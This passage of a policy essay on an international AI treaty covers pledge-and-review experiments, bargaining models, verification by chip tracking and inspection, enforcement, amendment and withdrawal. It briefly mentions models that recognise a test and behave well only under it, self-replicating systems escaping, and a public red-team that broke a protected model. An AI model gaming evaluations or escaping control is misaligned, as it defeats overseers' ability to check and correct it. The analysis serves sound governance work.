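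Laboratory estimates of crowding out range from zero to complete, with most in between. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. Chan, Godby and colleagues (1998), in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, compared compulsory transfers of two sizes. Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, instead had each person divide money with a charity of her choice. That game is less like a treaty because the donor has no partners whose behaviour could reassure her.

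Outside the laboratory, the econometric studies of charitable giving that Andreoni reviewed found crowding out of only 5 to 28%. He suspected that people keep giving because of sympathy, peer pressure and political commitment, which his experiment deliberately excluded. Governments also have political commitments, to voters and allies, so the experiment's figure of 71.5% may well be too high for them.

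These results are mildly encouraging for a treaty on testing. The minimum raised total contributions despite heavy crowding out. According to Schmidt and Ockenfels, minimums also helped in most later experiments, whether the players chose them or an authority imposed them.

### Pledges, reviews and common commitments

Players in Andreoni's game could not announce what they intended to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, added announcements and peer review to a game played by 195 students in Magdeburg. Each group of five had 100 chips, 25 of them worth 10 cents each and the others €1. Each chip contributed paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100.

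Past the threshold, each €1 chip a player contributed was therefore worth 45 cents to that player and €2.25 to the group. Everyone gained if all contributed, but each player was tempted to leave it to the others.

Each group first chose a target and each player then pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. The players contributed in two stages, and between the stages they could see what the others had contributed. In three of the four versions they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either before contributing, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

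The reviews affected players' targets and pledges more than their contributions. With a review at the start or the end, players proposed targets about 13 chips higher than without one, and higher targets led to higher pledges. Contributions rose most, by 19%, when the review came at the end, but this increase was only borderline statistically significant. The average risk of losing €20 was then 62%, compared with 84% without any review. In every version, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges.

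The most useful finding for a two-layer treaty is that cooperative players who saw others contribute very little in the first stage cut their own contributions in the second. Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, and six contributed 50 or fewer. In the unsuccessful groups, an average of 1.7 players gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, against 0.1 in the successful ones. A compulsory first-stage minimum of six chips would have prevented such low contributions and might have kept the others cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test a minimum, so this is only an inference, but it fits the reassurance that Andreoni described.

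Schmidt and Ockenfels directly compared a common minimum with individual commitments. Their 500 participants in Munich played in groups of four. In the main experiments, players had different amounts of money, gained different amounts from the group's project, and could negotiate before contributing. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, in which each player decided only for herself, as governments do under the Paris Agreement. Others had to agree unanimously on a full list of different commitments, as negotiators attempted for the Kyoto Protocol. In a third version, each negotiator proposed one minimum for everybody in the talks, and the lowest proposal applied to all.

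| What players negotiated | Share who joined the talks, with binding commitments | Contributions, binding | Contributions, not binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A list of different commitments | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| A common minimum | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The table shows contributions as percentages of the amount that would have been best for the group. A common minimum produced far higher contributions than individual commitments and attracted almost as many players. Even an unenforced minimum did better than enforced individual commitments.

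The reason is that a player who raises her individual commitment gets nothing extra from the others in return, but if hers is the lowest proposal for a common minimum, raising it makes everyone in the talks contribute more. Agreeing on a list of different commitments could also have raised everyone's contributions, but only 43% of those negotiations ended in agreement, because each player wanted a list in which she contributed less. When all four players had identical circumstances, the list worked as well as the common minimum, presumably because equal shares were an obvious choice.

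This is good evidence that a common minimum can achieve more than pledges alone. It is weaker evidence for combining the two, because no group negotiated both a common minimum and individual pledges. Players could exceed the minimum, and average contributions were ten percentage points above average commitments. But the averages include players who stayed out of the talks, so the gap doesn't show how many members exceeded their own minimum.

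Setting the minimum at the lowest proposal also gives a reluctant party great power. If one of the four proposes zero, the minimum is zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognise that some of the world's 192 countries will always oppose an ambitious policy, and suggest starting with a club of major powers. That advice is hard to apply to AI because one of the two leading powers is also among the most reluctant.

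### Why pledges may be smaller but attract more states

The best-known model of bargaining over pledges is by the economist Bård Harstad. In *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (Harstad, 2022), all governments propose contributions at the same time, each only for itself, and then decide whether to accept the whole set. The agreement takes effect if every government accepts; otherwise, they start again after a delay. A government can therefore reject the set because another's pledge is too small, but it can't propose a larger pledge for that government or make its own pledge conditional on the other's.

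One of Harstad's examples has two countries. Each country's payoff is the other's contribution minus half the square of its own:

payoff = other's contribution − (own contribution)² ÷ 2

The two countries do best together when each contributes 1, which gives each a payoff of 0.5. Suppose instead that both expect to settle on 0.5 each, with a payoff of 0.375, and that waiting for another round reduces that payoff by 10%. If Country A cuts its pledge to 0.47, Country B would get 0.345 by accepting, which is less than it expected but more than the 0.338 it could get by waiting. Country B therefore accepts, and Country A's payoff rises to about 0.39.

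Country B can do the same, and as long as a pledge is above zero, there is a reason to cut it a little further. If governments know exactly how patient the others are, the stable result is a contribution of zero, which in the model means that each country does only what is in its own interest anyway.

Pledges are larger when the other country's patience is hard to predict. Country B's patience might depend on elections and other business at home. In a year when it would lose only 5% from delay, it could get 0.356 by waiting, so it would refuse the offer of 0.345. Country A has to pledge before it knows how patient Country B is that year, so it pledges more to reduce the risk of a refusal. Pledges are smaller when both countries tend to be patient in the same years, because Country B is then more likely to refuse in years when delay does Country A little harm.

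As a result, each government gives some weight, *w*, to the others' interests, but less than it gives to its own. In the example, both countries pledge *w*. Conventional bargaining, in which one side's concession depends on the other's, corresponds to a weight of 1 and produces the best joint outcome. Harstad thinks *w* is normally below one half when governments bargain by pledging.

Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, adds an earlier step in which countries decide whether to join. With suitable units, each of *n* identical members pledges *w*(*n* − 1) more than it would do alone. As membership grows, each member has to do more for the others, and eventually a country does better by leaving. A low *w* makes membership cheaper and postpones that point. The largest stable membership is:

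*n* = 1 + 2/*w* (rounded down to a whole number)

| Weight on others' interests (*w*) | Each pledge if three countries join | Stable membership | Each pledge at that membership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (conventional bargaining) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 1/97 | 0.02 | 195 | 2 | 390 |

For any given group of countries, pledging produces smaller contributions than conventional bargaining. But more countries join under pledging, which can raise the total. The weight of 1/97 is illustrative rather than measured, because Harstad chose it to match the 195 countries in the Paris Agreement.

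The prediction of a higher total is less secure than the prediction of wider membership. *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* (Eichner and Schopf, 2021) uses a related model in which the Paris approach also attracts a large coalition and the Kyoto approach a small one, but the Kyoto approach is still better for everyone in a large set of cases. A laboratory test of a simplified version of the bargaining model also had a mixed result. Pledging improved outcomes in every setting, even without the uncertainty that the theory requires. The experimenters suggest that pledging lets cooperative players find out without risk whether their partners are cooperative too.

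The case for pledges also depends on how many countries matter. In Harstad's model, once all the important countries have joined, there is no point in attracting more, and conventional bargaining does better than pledges. This seems to fit frontier AI, where the United States and China do most of the development. Conventional bargaining can sustain three members in the model, enough to include both. But the model assumes that every member values the others' contributions equally, and no government in it objects to international rules on principle.

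Another way to keep a demanding treaty together is to reserve benefits, such as trade advantages, for members. In an earlier version of *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad (2018) argues that such benefits are useful mainly because they let a coalition bargain harder without losing many members. They might also let an AI treaty include more binding prohibitions.

The model also offers some support for the escape-route concern. Harstad found that countries willing to join under any procedure switch to pledging too soon, in some cases when conventional bargaining would be better for the world as a whole. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because the willing countries in the model abandon the tougher method themselves, while the worry about an AI treaty is that unwilling countries will talk them out of it.

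### When the floor and the pledges cover different subjects

The students in these experiments are poor stand-ins for governments. They made their decisions alone, within two hours, with around $13 or €20 at stake, and in the pledging experiment they could see exactly what everyone else contributed. A government has to persuade a parliament, a finance ministry and several companies, and may never learn what its rivals' AI laboratories are doing.

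Some of these differences could make the effect larger among states, and others could make it smaller. A finance ministry may be quicker than a student to cut voluntary spending when a treaty adds compulsory spending, but a testing law that already covers 50% of models will probably stay in force even if a treaty requires only 30%. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the effect can occur than of its size among states.

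For AI, whether the floor and the pledges cover the same subject is at least as important. In all the experiments, compulsory and voluntary contributions went into the same pot, as they would with a same-scale floor. Most proposed AI treaties have a separate-subject floor, which changes how each of the four effects would work.

The prohibitions would mostly not replace voluntary effort. Country A, for example, can't count its ban on automated nuclear launch towards its pledge to test 60% of its large models. Some competition for staff would remain. If Country C has ten AI officials and needs six of them to enforce the prohibitions, only four are left to set up its testing centre. But the same officials might do both jobs, since people who can test a model for self-replication can test it for other dangers. A prohibition could fully replace voluntary effort only where it requires testing itself,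 as the redrafted article on self-replication does.

A mandatory minimum can still act as a ceiling for political reasons. A ban on self-copying systems doesn't tell governments how many models to test, but a government can tell voters that the treaty has dealt with dangerous AI, and legislators who have just spent a year ratifying it may not want another AI bill. This excuse would be easiest to make if the treaty had a sweeping title and a very short list of prohibitions. There is little direct evidence on how often governments do this, so the risk is a reason to word the treaty carefully, not to drop the mandatory minimum.

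Reassurance becomes weaker and depends on which acts the treaty bans. A country may hesitate to require strict testing because its companies would release their models later than foreign competitors. A ban on automated nuclear launch would not ease that concern. Requiring every party to block the release of systems without reasonable safeguards would help more, because foreign developers would also have to spend time and money on safety. Governments that see one another respect a ban may plausibly come to trust one another on other subjects too, but none of these experiments tested this.

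The reciprocity that made a common minimum so successful in Munich could also work within the treaty's binding prohibitions. Negotiators would be choosing how much conduct a ban covers, not a number. If every party has to accept the same wording, a government that agrees to a broader ban on itself also gets a broader ban on its rivals, which it could not get by raising its own self-set pledge. This gives it a reason to support a broader ban if it wants to restrain those rivals more than it wants to stay free.

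Governments can still use pledges to avoid binding prohibitions, because doing so doesn't depend on the two sharing a common scale. It may even be easier when they cover separate subjects, since negotiators can move a whole topic from the prohibitions to the pledges. Suppose the draft forbids parties to allow the release of models that help people make biological weapons. A reluctant government could offer instead to pledge that its developers will test for this danger. Other governments may accept because the offer sounds constructive and they badly want that government's signature. The treaty would then not require anyone to withhold a model that failed the test.

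Reluctant governments can find such alternatives without a formal system of pledges, as the United States did when it proposed optional guidelines at the November talks on autonomous weapons. A pledge system therefore harms the treaty only when a reluctant government would otherwise have accepted the ban, for example after another year of pressure. If the government would have rejected the ban anyway, its pledge may add something to the treaty. Other governments can't easily tell these cases apart, because a government that is willing to give in has good reason to hide it.

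Negotiators could limit the damage by agreeing on the prohibitions before they discuss what belongs in national schedules. They could also refuse a schedule from any state that has not accepted all the prohibitions, so that no government could get credit for pledging while avoiding the bans. This would pressure only states that valued taking part, and the United States could publish the same promises on its own and lose very little.

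## Checking the two layers and turning shared pledges into binding rules

Refusing to accept a schedule from states that reject the prohibitions works only if other governments can tell which states obey them. If Country B accuses Country A of running a self-copying system, it is alleging a breach of international law and may want others to impose penalties, so it needs evidence that they will accept even if Country A denies everything. Showing that a state missed a pledge takes much less proof. If Country A promised outside testing of 60% of its large models and reports that it reached only 52%, a reviewer can publish both figures. A reviewer's mistake causes Country A some embarrassment until somebody corrects it.

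The evidence also has to show that Country A's government is responsible. If a company released the system, Country B would have to show that Country A failed to take reasonable measures, for example that it had no testing law or ignored a warning. Much of that evidence would be public. If Country A's armed forces ran the system, the government itself would have committed the breach, but this would be far harder to prove.

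### What other governments could detect

Arms inspectors have often relied on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 American-Soviet treaty banned only one of them. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument can show in advance what harm an AI system might do, so most proposals for checking AI agreements focus on computer chips and the people who use them.

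| Method | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and monitoring data centres | Training runs above a computing limit | Anything that needs few chips |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips, missing safeguards | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Incident reports | Systems that have escaped or attacked others | Near misses, and incidents that companies or governments hide |
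| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects of any size | Small and loyal teams |

Limits on large training runs are the easiest prohibitions to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre declares what its chips did, inspectors rerun some of the declared work, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. Suppose a centre has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run at the superintelligence draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes at least 281,000 chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are not enough for such a run. But a cheat could combine unexplained hours from several centres, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones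 too.

Undeclared data centres are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as dangerous systems come to need less computing. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At full efficiency, 10,000 H100s could finish a run at the draft's limit in little more than a day. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. New chips are easier to follow because very few companies can make them.

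Inspectors could start work before better monitoring technology is available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could circumvent monitoring devices in or beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

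Outsiders can check a ban on releasing unsafe models partly by testing the public versions. A dishonest developer might recognise the test and make its model behave well, or use a different model in private. Inspectors therefore need to confirm that the model they test is the one in actual use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model and the test in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code approved by both sides and reveals neither side's secrets. Current chips may not be secure enough against a powerful state.

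Incident reports would matter most for self-replication, because an escaped system would leave copies on other people's computers. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found gaps in existing reporting rules. For example, they don't require reports of near misses or provide a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. An escape that engineers stopped in time might be the best warning other countries could get. Governments may also hesitate to report incidents that others could cite as breaches of the floor. A treaty could reduce that reluctance by counting a prompt report as evidence that a government took reasonable measures.

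A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is almost impossible to check, because the system might need few chips and no nuclear power would show foreigners its command network. The same goes for bans on secret police surveillance and many military uses. Intelligence agencies might learn of a breach, but could struggle to convince other governments without exposing their sources. States may still want such a ban as a public commitment, as long as they don't claim that inspectors can enforce it.

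*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states get around some of this secrecy by deploying AI agents that carry out instructions but refuse any action that violates a chosen treaty. That might appeal to a government that won't let foreigners watch how it uses its agents. Other states would still have to confirm that it had deployed the right agents and was not secretly running others.

### Responses to a breach of the floor

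International law lets states demand that a violator stop and repair the damage. After a serious breach, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows the other parties, if they all agree, to suspend or end the treaty. That threat is useful when states have exchanged trade concessions, but it works badly for most AI prohibitions, because a state gains nothing by responding to a violation with the release of its own self-copying system.

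Drafters therefore need other responses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives an accused state five days to explain itself. The treaty's executive council can then call for an inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a breach, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, parties may sabotage or attack facilities being used to build superintelligence.

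The United States and China could each use their veto on the council to block an inspection of their own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. But no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The draft's military clause lets a party use force on evidence it considers credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. Hidden data centres are hard to identify, so a mistaken attack could start a war. In a treaty with only a few prohibitions, authorising force would probably lose more in support than it gained in deterrence.

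Baker and colleagues separate checking from punishment, as nuclear inspectors do when they refer suspected breaches to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can both veto action there, so enforcing a treaty against either would depend largely on publicity and on whatever restrictions other governments were willing to impose. Losing shared computing power or technical help would be a more serious threat to a smaller state. The treaty could also make refusing an inspection a breach, so that other governments would not have to prove what was inside the building.

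National authorities would have to stop most private violations. But according to the survey of twenty middle powers, almost none of those countries' AI evaluation bodies have the power to act on what they find.

### Should a missed pledge cost anything?

Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to AI benefits depend on meeting treaty duties. Extending this condition to self-set pledges would encourage governments to promise less. Suppose Country A thinks that outside experts will test 52%, 58% or 64% of its large models, with equal probability. If missing a pledge brings only criticism, it can promise 60% and try to reach it. If it would lose access to shared computing power, the safe promise is 52%. Its record would then look perfect, but its officials would have less reason to push for more testing.

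Benefits could instead depend on respecting the prohibitions, filing a schedule, reporting honestly and answering questions. Even these procedural duties need some consequence for noncompliance. The Paris Agreement has no penalty for submitting climate plans late, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that most parties missed the February 2025 deadline for new ones.

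Money for a particular project is a reasonable exception. If other states pay for Country C's testing centre in stages, they can withhold the next payment when construction stops. Country C would lose the project's money but keep its other benefits.

### How a pledge could become binding

Incident reporting is an example of how a shared pledge could become a binding rule. Suppose the treaty has 60 parties and 42 of them have pledged that developers will report serious incidents by a deadline. Ten promise three days, 20 promise seven and 12 promise fifteen. The treaty might require a review once two-thirds of the parties have had pledges on the same subject for a full three-year round.

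The technical body would first have to turn 42 differently worded promises into one rule. It would define a serious incident and decide whether the clock starts when the incident happens or when the developer notices it. It would also show how many states would have to do more under each possible deadline. All 42 states already promise to meet a 15-day limit, so that limit would mainly affect the other 18. A seven-day limit would require 30 states to do more than they now promise, and a three-day limit would require 50 to do so.

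The parties would then vote on the rule or negotiate it, and the treaty would specify whether objectors could stay out. The Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants is one model. An expert committee assesses a chemical and recommends whether to restrict it, and the parties decide whether to add it to an annex. For most parties, the restriction takes effect after a year unless they formally reject it, so a party can stay out but has to do so publicly.

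If the AI treaty's parties adopted the 15-day limit, they would all have to report incidents within 15 days, though Country A could still pledge to do so within three. A later government could not stop reporting incidents without breaching the treaty.

A state that wants to avoid binding rules may keep its pledges vague if it knows that popular ones could become compulsory through this process. An opt-out would reassure it but would weaken the rule. The measures that attract the most pledges will also tend to be easy to adopt, so the process is better at bringing lagging states up to common practice than at producing ambitious new duties.

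### Consensus, votes and new protocols

| Route | Who has to agree | Whom the change binds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by consensus | Every party | Normally the parties that ratify it | One state can block it |
| Majority adjustment, as in the Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds of voting parties, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | Every party | It can only adjust rules that already exist |
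| Annex with an opt-out | Usually a large majority | Every party that does not object in time | The most important states may object |
| New protocol | The states that negotiate it | The states that ratify it | It can take years and bind only a few |

Requiring consensus for amendments protects reluctant states but makes change rare. Governments have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; they meet every five years to discuss how to apply it. The superintelligence draft requires consensus only within its executive council, so the United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone. That would be quick, but a state could be bound by amendments it never ratified.

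The Montreal Protocol's parties also try for consensus. If they fail, they can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already controls, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each state has to ratify. An AI treaty could likewise let its parties vote to shorten a reporting deadline from 15 days to seven, but require ratification for a new ban on mass surveillance.

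Requiring a majority in each of two groups would be awkward to copy. If one group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. A larger group of states with advanced AI companies would avoid this, but those two countries might then refuse to join. A workable compromise would use majority votes for technical details, an opt-out annex for duties that began as pledges, and ratification for new prohibitions.

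### How long new rules take

Villalobos and Maas measure the time from when a framework convention took effect to when a later agreement under it did. Measuring between the dates when governments adopted the texts gives rather different results.

| Later agreement | Gap between taking effect | Gap between adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 4 months | 2.5 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | 11 years | 5.5 years |
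| Paris Agreement | 22 years | 23.5 years |

Montreal's four-month gap is misleading because governments had adopted the protocol before the ozone convention took effect. Kyoto's 11 years include seven years of ratification, so the negotiations were shorter than the total. Villalobos and Maas also cite two biodiversity protocols, which took effect 10 and 21 years after their convention did.

Even the ozone timetable is slow for AI. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall about 16-fold in two and a half years. Over 11 years it would fall about 177,000-fold, though the trend is unlikely to last that long. The treaty therefore needs a quick procedure for adjusting computing limits and lists of safeguards. Changes to a ban on automated nuclear launch can go through ordinary amendments, because the ban's meaning depends much less on the latest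 models.

### Removing rules that are out of date

Some limits may become unnecessary as safety methods improve, and others may stop working as AI needs less computing power. Finke considers possible conditions under which states could relax a limit on training, including approval by an expert council, progress in safety research and a period without serious incidents. Each has a weakness. For example, experts and governments may weigh risks differently, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident.

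Safety tests can also mislead. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits after the first result would have been premature.

Finke proposes that the whole agreement end after five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. An expiry date makes governments reconsider an old rule, but developers can prepare to resume as soon as the rule lapses. A single state can also end the rule by refusing to extend it. Expiry dates therefore suit experimental computing limits better than a ban on automated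 nuclear launch, which does not become less useful with age.

### Leaving the treaty

Finke surveyed how states can leave comparable treaties. None of the treaties defines when its purpose has been achieved and it should end. Several arms treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and in practice the state judges for itself whether they have.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has given notice |
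|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
| START (1991) | 6 months | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, longer if the state is at war | Nobody |
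| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | United States, twice |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after an initial 4 years | Nobody |

Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.

For an agreement to limit AI training, Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines a state outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to match the leading parties and is starting to build a data centre for them. The parties should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might keep the parties bound by the limit while the outsider overtook them. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI,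 Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

The superintelligence draft makes a departing state wait 12 months and remove or disable its large chip clusters in that time. This protects the remaining parties much more, but a government that has decided to race ahead is unlikely to give up its chips first. Both periods are compromises between the interests of the departing state and those of the states that remain.

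Finke's reasoning does not apply to most short lists of prohibitions. No country needs to release a self-copying system within four months to keep up with a rival. A year's notice of withdrawal would give the other countries time to negotiate, strengthen their defences and look for violations. If the treaty also limited training, that limit could have a separate exit clause, so that a state worried about a competitor could leave it without abandoning the other bans.

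### What happens to pledges when a major state leaves

If the treaty accepted schedules of pledges only from states bound by all the prohibitions, and the United States withdrew from the prohibitions, its schedule would lapse too and it would no longer have to report on it. To avoid losing that information, the treaty could accept American reports without counting them as pledges, while ending the country's votes and member benefits.

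Other countries' schedules would remain legally in place, though some governments might weaken them at the next round. The Paris Agreement is a mildly reassuring precedent, since no other state has followed the United States out. The prohibitions are more vulnerable because, in the earlier example of two rival AI leaders, a leader that kept to a ban while the other broke it did worse than if neither had complied. China might therefore leave soon after the United States, or remain a party but stop complying.

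Some pledges depend directly on the departing state. If Country A had promised to pay for Country C's testing centre, Country A's exit could leave the building half finished unless a separate contract covered the money. Pledges that governments have turned into national law are safer. An American law requiring outside tests would stay in force after the United States withdrew, until Congress repealed it.
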